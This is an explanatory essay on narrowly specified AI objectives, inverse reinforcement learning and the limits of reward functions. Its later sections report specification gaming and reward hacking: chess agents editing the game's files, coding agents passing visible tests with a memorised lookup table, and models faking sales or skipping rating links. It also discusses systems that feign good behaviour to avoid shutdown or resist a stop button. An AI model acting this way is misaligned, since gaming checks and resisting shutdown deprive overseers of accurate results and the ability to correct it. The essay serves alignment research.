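# Narrowly specified objectives in AI systems, and how one system can infer another's objective

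## Objectives, rewards and behaviour: the basic ideas

The objective of an AI system is whatever its choices serve to bring about. Engineers usually write it as a function that scores outcomes on a few measurable things, such as points in a game or parcels delivered on time. Such an objective is narrow because it leaves out most of what the designers care about, and the system may behave in ways that nobody wanted and that the objective did nothing to prevent. A person or another AI system that sees only the behaviour may need to work out the objective behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of how to do this.

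The vocabulary for both problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

### A delivery robot and two roads

Imagine a robot that carries a parcel from a depot to a customer's door. A lane leads there in two steps, but a parked van sometimes blocks it. A ring road crosses a bridge and takes three steps, but it is always clear.

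A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. Here it is the robot's position: depot, lane, ring road, bridge or door. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. At the depot it can enter the lane or the ring road; everywhere else it can only drive on. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. If the robot drives on from the lane, it reaches the door with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the van blocks it and it loses a step. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, which is 10 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for any other.

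The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The *return* is the discounted sum of all the rewards on a journey:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot taking the ring road receives its reward of 10 on the third step, so its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The van makes the lane's return uncertain, so let V be the expected return of a robot standing in the lane. Then V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 9.76. Discounting this by one more step, for the move from the depot, gives 8.78.

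A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each state, possibly with some randomness, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. This robot's optimal policy is to take the lane. The setup as a whole is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the standard formal version.

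The optimal policy also depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so it can change while the reward function stays the same. If the robot gets past the van with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, the lane is worth 7.83 and the ring road becomes the better choice. If the probability stays at 0.4 but γ is lowered to 0.5, the lane is better again, worth 2.86 against the ring road's 2.5, because under steep discounting the chance of an early arrival outweighs the risk of a long wait.

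### What the designer wants, writes down and gets

This example involves three objectives, any two of which can differ. The *specified objective* is the one the designer wrote down or trained the system on, in this case ten points for arrival. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, which surely includes an undamaged parcel and unhurt pedestrians. The *pursued objective* is the one the finished system acts on.

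Suppose the lane crosses a school playground. The designer would want the robot to go round during breaks, but the reward function has no term for children, so the optimal policy crosses the playground at any hour. Here the robot pursues exactly what the designer specified, so the fault is in the specification. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, repeats a textbook example of the same fault, in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Researchers call this specification gaming. It occurs in language models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without improving the answers.

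A system can pursue a different objective from the one specified, even when the specification is right. Suppose every customer in the robot's training had a blue door. "Go to the address on the parcel" and "go to the blue door" would then get the same reward on every training run, so training could produce a robot that acts on either. The two objectives would first lead to different behaviour when a customer had a green door. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a similar example, with red doors in a maze, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

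Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same thing in a trained system. Their agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it often shared the world with an expert bot that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters substituted an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that too, even as its reward, which it could observe, became increasingly negative. The reward signal had been correct throughout training. The experimenters also tried flipping the agent's view of the world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the anti-expert case as goal misgeneralisation, because in that case the agent could still navigate well but used this skill to do something its designers had not asked for.

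Either fault can make the pursued objective differ from the intended one, which is the difference the robot's neighbours would notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces misalignment to a specification that is either incorrect or underspecified. An underspecified one fits several objectives that agree on the training data but differ on new data. The two faults can also combine. The same paper cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which AI systems rewarded in training for small-scale gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and alter their reward function. The faults may also cancel each other out. If roadworks had closed the lane throughout training, the robot might have learned always to use the ring road. It would then spare the playground, as its designer wished,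 although nothing in its reward function favours doing so.

Terminology varies. Shah and colleagues, following earlier work by Ortega and others, use the terms ideal, design and revealed objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the specified objective the base objective.

The pursued objective is the hardest of these notions to define. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a human designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't optimise for anything itself. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. If training produced that objective, they call it a mesa-objective. They separately define a behavioural objective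 as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, since its behaviour is optimal for the objective "score 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does", but knowing this is not useful.

Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition. A goal is consistent with a system's behaviour in some setting if the behaviour there can be seen as performing that task well, whether or not the system contains any representation of the goal. Under this definition, a system may have different goals in different settings and no unique revealed objective. The goal may also be a mixture of simpler ones. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which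 monsters were nearly always present, and later played episodes of 200 steps, in which the monsters were often gone after the early steps. These agents kept collecting shields that no longer served any purpose, and collected more of them than agents trained on longer episodes did, but they did not neglect the apples altogether. Their goal lay somewhere between the intended objective and always collecting shields.

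Researchers also disagree about what misalignment is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that Ngo and Bales locate it in a system's goals, while Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. An observer who sees only behaviour can treat a pursued objective only as a hypothesis, which is useful if it predicts what the system does in situations not yet seen. Showing that the system represents the objective internally would take evidence from inside the system.

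### From an objective to behaviour, and back

The designer specifies an objective as a reward function, and training searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inference works backwards from behaviour to the objective. Kang describes the data for inference as a log of states, actions and next states, without the rewards.

Worry about the forward direction is older than reinforcement learning. In December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture that *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He compared such machines to the magic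 in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He warned that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they need to know beforehand that the "purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want and not a mere "colorful imitation" of it. Wiener thought much of the danger came from speed, because a machine that follows instructions literally does limited harm if its owner can stop it in time.

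Inferring an objective from behaviour has its roots in economics. Paul Samuelson introduced what became revealed preference theory in 1938, hoping to free the theory of consumer choice from unobservable mental states. As Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization*, the core idea is that a person who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not available. If someone's choices follow this rule, an economist can infer a preference from them. But people break the rule for ordinary reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices look inconsistent until the observer learns that, to her, taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

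Revealed preference mostly concerns single choices, but the robot makes choices in sequence, and an early one may make sense only because of what it leads to later. Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward function from such sequences in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated it in its standard form, which is to recover the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They wanted to use solutions to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. They also faced the difficulty that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

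### The planner in between

The word "optimal" in their statement is an assumption about the *planner*, the process inside the observed system that turns its objective into behaviour, errors included. An observer sees only the behaviour, so it must assume something about the planner before it can conclude anything about the objective. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this assumption the *behavioural model*.

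With the original values of 8.78 for the lane and 8.1 for the ring road, an observer who sees the robot take the ring road could explain the choice in several ways. If the observer assumes an optimal planner, the robot's objective must include something besides arrival that counts against the lane, perhaps a penalty for crossing the playground. But the planner may be *Boltzmann-rational*, picking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Such a robot takes the ring road about one time in three even if it pursues only arrival, so a single trip is weak evidence about its objective. The robot may also pursue only arrival but plan perfectly from an old map that shows the lane as closed, in which case an observer who infers a penalty on the lane has mistaken a false belief for a preference. Philosophers raise the same objection against economists who reduce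 preference to choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, a complex choice, such as choosing a university course, depends on what the chooser expects to result as well as on how the chooser values that result.

According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL methods use one of three behavioural models: optimality, Boltzmann-rationality, or causal entropy maximisation, in which the system maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. All three in effect assume that the observed system is optimal apart from some noise. None of them fits behaviour based on the old map, unless the observer knows about the map.

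A mistake about the planner can lead an observer to infer the wrong objective, as it does in the old map example, but some mistakes are harmless. Econometricians have long modelled a worker or a shopper as someone who adds a private random shock to the value of each option and then takes the best. Computer scientists separately developed a model of a planner with a bonus for randomness. Kang proves that, with a suitable distribution of shocks and a matching size of bonus, the same reward function and discount rate produce the same policy in both models. An observer therefore cannot tell the models apart from behaviour, and one who picks the wrong model still infers the same rewards.

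### Why one AI system might need another's objective

One reason to infer another system's objective is to cooperate with it. A machine that loads parcels can help the delivery robot more if it can tell whether the robot is short of time or avoiding the playground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward, though only the human knows the reward function. If the robot sees someone head for the coffee machine every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. They also prove that it is generally not best for the robot to passively watch a human who acts as if alone, because the human can teach it more by giving up a little reward to demonstrate on purpose. This result depends on the shared reward. Two AI systems working for rival firms have no such common interest, and either might do better by hiding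 its objective.

Competition is another reason to infer an agent's objective. Wiener observed that a chess player may properly base their play on an opponent's recorded habits and need not prepare for a perfect opponent. Nelson fought his sea battles on the same principle. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list modelling other agents, "both adversarial and cooperative", among the motives for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

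A robot's past behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour while conditions stay the same. If the city opens a third road to the customer's door, a log of the robot's past turnings contains nothing about that road, but an observer who knows the robot's objective and has a sound model of its planner can work out whether the robot will use it. The McGill University slides describe it as a presupposition of the field that the reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Such predictions depend on inferring the objective correctly. Someone who had watched the sphere-visiting agent only in training could reasonably have concluded that it pursued the correct order, and would have been wrong about what it did beside the anti-expert.

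Finally, an *alignment audit* is an investigation of whether a trained model has objectives its developers did not want. Good behaviour in training is not enough to rule this out. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems, both knowledgeable and intelligent. One does its task as its designers intended. The other pursues something else but behaves well to avoid being shut down. The two act exactly alike in training, so an auditor has to find out why a model behaves well. The auditor may well be an AI system itself because, as Wiener argued in 1960, machines can finish their work long before people understand how they did it, and human criticism may then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

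## What makes an objective narrow, and when that does harm

People call an objective narrow for at least three different reasons. The delivery robot's objective is narrow because it mentions only one feature of the world, arrival. An objective may also count as narrow because the system acts in a limited domain, as a robot does if it never leaves the warehouse. Or the *objective space* may be small, so that the designer can write down only a few different objectives. If the robot's control panel offers nothing but weights on time and fuel, no setting can express a concern for playgrounds. (An observer's objective space can be too small as well, and such an observer would misread a robot that avoids the playground.)

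An objective can be narrow in one sense and not in another. A chess program's objective covers only the result of the game, which is harmless because the program can only move pieces on a board. A household robot's objective might have two hundred terms and still include nothing about the family's cat.

The word "narrow" is similarly ambiguous in research on how machines could learn what people want. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses it for learning a person's subgoals and instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. Narrowness in Shah's sense comes in degrees. An algorithm that learns which food someone likes is very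 narrow, and one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them is hardly narrow at all.

The two definitions classify imitation differently. A robot that copies a human courier turn by turn does what people want on that courier's streets, so it meets Shah's definition. But it doesn't meet Christiano's if it hasn't learned a subgoal, such as reaching the shop before closing time. When a commenter raised this, Shah agreed that the definitions differ but thought they described the same thing, since a good enough imitator would have to learn the subgoals anyway. That is plausible for a very good imitator but less so for a crude one. Neither definition depends on how many features an objective involves. "Keep the customer happy" is a subgoal, so it is narrow under Christiano's definition, even though it may depend on dozens of features.

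The argument that narrow objectives do harm is based on the features they omit. It also depends on the domain, because a system that can affect only a few things can do only limited damage.

### How an omission turns into a loss

Stuart Russell, quoted in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), argues that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care about one of those variables. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a system will always set them to extreme values.

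They describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which the designer wants more of. Their argument starts from three premises:

1. The specified objective mentions only some of the attributes.
2. The attributes draw on shared resources. Once the system has used these up, more of one attribute means less of another.
3. The system optimises strongly. It goes on changing the world until its score is as close as it likes to the highest score possible.

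If the system settles in some state, every attribute its objective omits must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use what that frees up to raise a mentioned one, and score higher, so it would not have settled. This can happen without any hostility, because lowering an omitted attribute does not itself reduce the system's score.

This alone does not prove harm, because the minimum might be tolerable. Harm requires a fourth premise, that the designer loses more from taking the last units away from the omitted attributes than they gain from adding those units to the included ones. For example, let x be the speed of a delivery and y the care taken, both drawing on the same ten units of effort, so that x + y = 10. The designer's true utility is ln x + ln y, but the objective includes only x.

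| Speed x | Care y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A system that starts at x = 2 helps the designer at first. The benefit peaks at the balanced split and is gone by x = 8. Beyond that point, the designer would have been better off without the system. This change does not show up in the objective, because x rises throughout the table. Moving from x = 9.9 to x = 9.99 adds 0.009 to ln x but subtracts 2.30 from ln y. As y approaches zero, true utility falls without bound.

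Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only two attributes and the others fall to zero, utility cannot exceed 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair, and true utility ended below its starting level each time.

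### What the theorem requires

Their main theorem states that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the designer is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second covers any utility level u, however low, any incomplete objective that is continuous and increases with each attribute it mentions, and any attribute it omits. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually brings the designer's utility down to u or below.

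Each condition does some work, as changes to the example show.

If the designer's utility were x + y, with no diminishing returns, every split would be worth 10, and the designer would lose nothing by trading y for x. The compactness condition fails here because that trade can continue forever without lowering utility. Roughly, it is enough for compactness that the designer cares less and less about each attribute as it grows, relative to the resources needed to increase it.

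If speed and care each had their own budget of ten units, the system would not have the incentive to lower care that drives y to zero in the table. It would still have no reason to protect care.

If a regulator kept y from falling below 2, the worst outcome would be x = 8, worth 2.77. The theorem therefore does not predict unlimited harm. In any actual world, a floor like this one limits the loss, and a lower floor allows a larger loss.

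If the objective included both attributes in the right proportions, the system would settle at the balanced split. If the objective stayed narrow but the system optimised it only weakly and stopped at x = 6, the designer's utility would be 3.18, nearly the best possible.

The logarithm only illustrates the theorem, which requires a utility that is finite in every state. The function −e^(−x) − e^(−y) meets all the conditions if x and y can be negative. With this function, the balanced split is worth −0.01, and the split with y = −5 is worth about −148.

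### One cauldron

The obvious way to avoid these problems is to give the system a modest goal. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests this idea on a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines the spell as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and looks for the action with the highest expected score.

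The broom has a reason to keep working even though this objective gives no credit for a second cauldron or an extra pail. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability can always go a little higher. The cauldron may leak, or "full" may turn out to mean slightly above the brim, so a broom that is 99.9% certain can still raise its expected score by fetching more water. If each further precaution halves the remaining doubt, ten of them reduce it from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and an eleventh still gives a higher expected score than stopping.

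Soares separates two faults in Mickey's instructions to the broom. Mickey left out other things he cares about, such as a dry floor, and he told the broom to maximise. Correcting either fault would help a good deal. If the objective also covered the floor, the broom would weigh a flood against a tiny gain in certainty that the cauldron was full. A broom that did not maximise would stop when the cauldron looked full.

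The theorem's reasoning applies here even though the score can never exceed 1. It requires only that more of the mentioned attribute always raises the score, and more security against an empty cauldron always raises it. The damage still depends on the theorem's floor. One broom with one pail in a stone cellar can do little damage, whereas Mickey's broom could flood the workshop.

### Caps, weaker optimisation, closed worlds and updates

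One response is to cap the objective, so that every plan with at least a 99% chance of a full cauldron scores the same. The theorem then no longer applies, because going beyond the cap does not raise the score. But the designer has to put the cap in roughly the right place. In the table, a cap at x = 6 lets the system stop at a true utility of 3.18, while a cap at x = 9.9 lets it stop at −0.01. A cap also does not determine which of the passing plans the system chooses. Flooding the workshop gives a better than 99% chance of a full cauldron, so it scores the same as carrying a few pails and stopping. People want a system with what Soares calls a "task-like" goal not to try too hard, but that is difficult to specify. Soares adds that a system with a limited overall goal may contain parts that maximise something without limit, such as the efficient use of memory.

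Another reply is to optimise less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give it a mathematical basis. They study objectives that score outcomes, whatever actions led to them, and compare two ways of being uninformed. A humanoid robot that runs an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless and safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between these two levels. To keep a fully capable agent above V, they prove, the designer must supply at least

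(1/p) × D(V, ε)

bits of information about what they want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The number ε is close to the value of maximising a random objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, here between coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε.

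Marklund and colleagues expect this amount to be prohibitive. They give the example of a coding agent for which describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends heavily on quantities that are hard to estimate. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. The proof also assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows for known clusters of outcomes with equal worth, and the bound keeps the same form.

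A result called Goldilocks' Law supports weak optimisation. Suppose the system maximises its score minus a penalty for departing from a safe default, and some default policies may turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, some objective and some strength of optimisation do better than the default. The table gives a small example, in which a system that starts at x = 2 and stops anywhere short of 8 leaves the designer better off.

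*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which makes it hard to know when to stop optimising. The breaking point is easy to find in the table only because there is a column for true utility, and a designer who could write that column would have used it as the objective. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Its premise would also fit a milder policy of optimising slowly and measuring along the way. Whether that is enough depends on whether people can undo the damage once they notice it, and Maier and colleagues believe that a loss of control would be irreversible.

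A designer can also keep the system in a closed environment, as chess programmers do. In the theorem's terms, this raises the floor. Soares mentions restricting a system to "whitelisted" domains that exclude any thinking about its own shutdown. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a related remedy, in which the system must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. With a suitable objective, any gain in score is then a gain in true utility. But the system can then use only spare resources. There are none in the table, so the system there could do nothing. It would also have to preserve a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

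The last reply is to keep changing the objective. At x = 2 and y = 8, a little more speed is worth four times as much to the designer as a little more care, so the objective should mention speed. At x = 5, the two are worth the same, and the designer should stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that an objective improves matters near the present state if it mentions the attributes the designer currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use. The system must also waste nothing and change the world slowly enough for the designer to react. A system that would destroy a lot of y for slightly more x should be switched off immediately. If the system also leaves unmentioned attributes alone, and each update mentions the attributes the designer cares about most and least, the process converges on the best attainable state.

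All of this assumes that the designer can still step in. Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails, which Soares thinks is realistic if a system can predict that being shut down would lower its score. A natural fix is to add a second objective, "be suspended", that takes over when someone presses a button. But if the system expects a higher score from one objective than from the other, it has a reason to cause or prevent the button press. Adjusting the scores so that it expects the same score from both removes that reason. However, the system then plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and would approve a software update that deletes the button's code. In 2017 Soares knew of no solution that avoided all these problems.

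### From a boat race to coding agents

The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described in December 2016. Players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent, trained on points, found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average. The premises of the omission argument all hold here, since the reward left out finishing and circling took time away from racing. The environment was closed, so the only harm was a lost game.

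Today's systems usually receive their tasks in words, and many can write and run code. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. The instruction did not specify how they should win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 won no game fairly and tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, which it could do by, for instance, editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

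Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's Astra, with a prompt saying that it would evaluate "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the prompt defined "own ability" as what the model can work out by its own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the contrast is too sharp to be chance, and it suggests that much of the behaviour came from a gap in the instruction. However, Astra never mentioned the engine in its final reports, which counts against a purely innocent explanation.

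In programming, the objective is often a set of automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. In one run, the agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

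Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, their term for exploiting the tests. This overcounts reward hacking, because an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails produces the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if inability is part of the cause. Inability is a much less plausible explanation for the lookup table.

The behaviour also occurs outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings, including a sales job in which the model can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales, and a help desk where it can avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. Every leading model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, compared before and after reinforcement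 learning on reasoning tasks, the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Both models in a pair faced the same tasks, so the wording of the tasks cannot fully explain the exploitation, and the models may have acquired another objective in training. Forbidding specific exploits, or letting the model give up on an impossible task, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

Gaming on this scale makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by how long the task takes people. The Decoder reports that the estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating,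 and that METR considered none of the figures reliable. Detected rates may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search evaluations for unprompted cheating, and regards its counts as lower bounds.

In December 2026, Cawley reported findings in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. Hoang's 20 engine-assisted games date from a few weeks earlier, so either the improvement is very recent or it depends a good deal on the task.

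## What reward functions and instructions cannot say

A designer who forgot to include playgrounds or dry floors in the objective could add them later. But even a designer who forgets nothing faces two limits. Some goals have no suitable reward function, and any description of a goal, in mathematics or in words, is finite, although a system may meet an unlimited range of situations.

### The reward hypothesis

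Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals fit this description.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part in most environments, the preferences also cover gambles over histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function and a discount rate can reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

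1. *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* If A is at least as good as B, this stays true when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
4. *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

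The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that preferences satisfying them follow the expected value of some utility function u. That function scores whole histories. The fifth axiom is what splits it into rewards for single steps. Write t·h for the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The axiom then states that

u(t·h) − u(t·k) = γ(t) × (u(h) − u(k)).

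If k is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). The utility of a history is then the utility of its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The reward for step t is u(t), which is called Markov because it depends only on the present step. The discount rate can vary from step to step, so the result is slightly more general than the standard setup, which uses a constant rate.

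### A goal that no reward function captures

Suppose the delivery robot shuttles between a footbridge and a tunnel, and in each it has to pass pedestrians on the left or the right. The designer doesn't mind which side it uses, provided it uses the same side in both places, so that people know what to expect. The robot has four deterministic policies: always left, always right, and two that use different sides in the two places. The designer wants a reward function that makes the two consistent policies optimal and the others worse.

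No reward function can make "always left" and "always right" both optimal without also making mixtures of the two optimal. Suppose both are optimal. Each policy visits both the bridge and the tunnel, so each must earn the highest possible return from both places onwards. Otherwise, a policy that switched to something better on arrival would beat it. On the bridge, therefore, passing on the left and then continuing optimally earns the highest possible return, and so does passing on the right. The same is true in the tunnel. Any policy that picks an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so "left on the bridge, right in the tunnel" is optimal, and so is "right on the bridge, left in the tunnel".

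If the choice of side has no effect on where the robot goes next, the designer cannot even rank both consistent policies above both mixed ones. A policy's return is its reward on the bridge plus its reward in the tunnel. Together, the two consistent policies use each side once in each place, and so do the two mixed policies, so both pairs have the same total return. If the consistent policies have returns of 10 and 8, the returns of the mixed policies must also add up to 18. At least one mixed policy then has a return of 9 or more, which is higher than the 8 of the second consistent policy.

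The argument comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their two-state example reverses this one by requiring the system to choose a different action in each state. They also mention the goal "always move in the same direction". When they drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found sets that no reward function could express under nearly every condition they tried. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer of the sets had a reward function. They also give a fast algorithm that, for a known finite environment, either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists.

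The goal of consistency violates the fifth axiom. Under this goal, the better side in the tunnel is whichever side the robot used on the bridge. The choice on the bridge can therefore reverse the preference between the two continuations, but the axiom allows a first step only to weaken or erase that preference.

The designer can get round this by picking a side. A reward of 1 for each pass on the left makes "always left" uniquely optimal, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that any single policy without randomness is optimal under some reward function. Picking a side does little harm if the side doesn't matter, but more if the system is better placed than the designer to choose, for example because the custom varies from town to town. Skalse and Abate also consider it too weak a standard to require only that a reward function make the desired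 policy optimal. Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so they require the reward function to rank imperfect policies correctly as well.

### Fairness, caution and keeping options open

Many goals involve several quantities, and a reward function cannot express some of these goals. Suppose two customers, Ann and Ben, both want a robot's only early delivery, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. The designer wants to make the lower of their two expected values as high as possible. If the robot always serves the same customer first, the other's expected value is 0. If it tosses a coin, each customer's expected value is 5, so the designer prefers the coin toss to either fixed choice. No reward function can produce this ranking, because the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the expected returns of the two fixed choices, and an average cannot exceed both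 numbers.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from adding up those rewards with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, such as "safety first, then speed", and limits, such as "go as fast as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents below one in a thousand trips". The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group of people.

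Bowling and colleagues show that a limit of this kind can violate independence. An option that exceeds the limit ranks below one that respects it, but if each is mixed with a very safe third option, the first may come within the limit and overtake the second. Engineers routinely set limits on average failure rates and know what they want from them. It therefore seems too quick to conclude that the goal was confused and the reward hypothesis is unaffected, as someone who thinks every rational preference satisfies independence would.

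Caution causes a different problem, because a cautious designer's right choice can depend on past earnings, and a Markov reward does not depend on them. Suppose a designer prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution with a utility that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root of total reward. The certain 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But if the robot has already collected 100, the certain 5 scores 10.25 and the gamble 10.27, so the robot should now gamble.

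Skalse and Abate prove that changing the reward function cannot fix this. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount rate is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled copy of the other, possibly with a constant added. Taking the square root of the return does not rescale it in this way, and neither do the other standard formulas for risk aversion. Exceptions exist in environments where the present state reveals the whole past, but a reward function that relied on one would not carry over to other environments.

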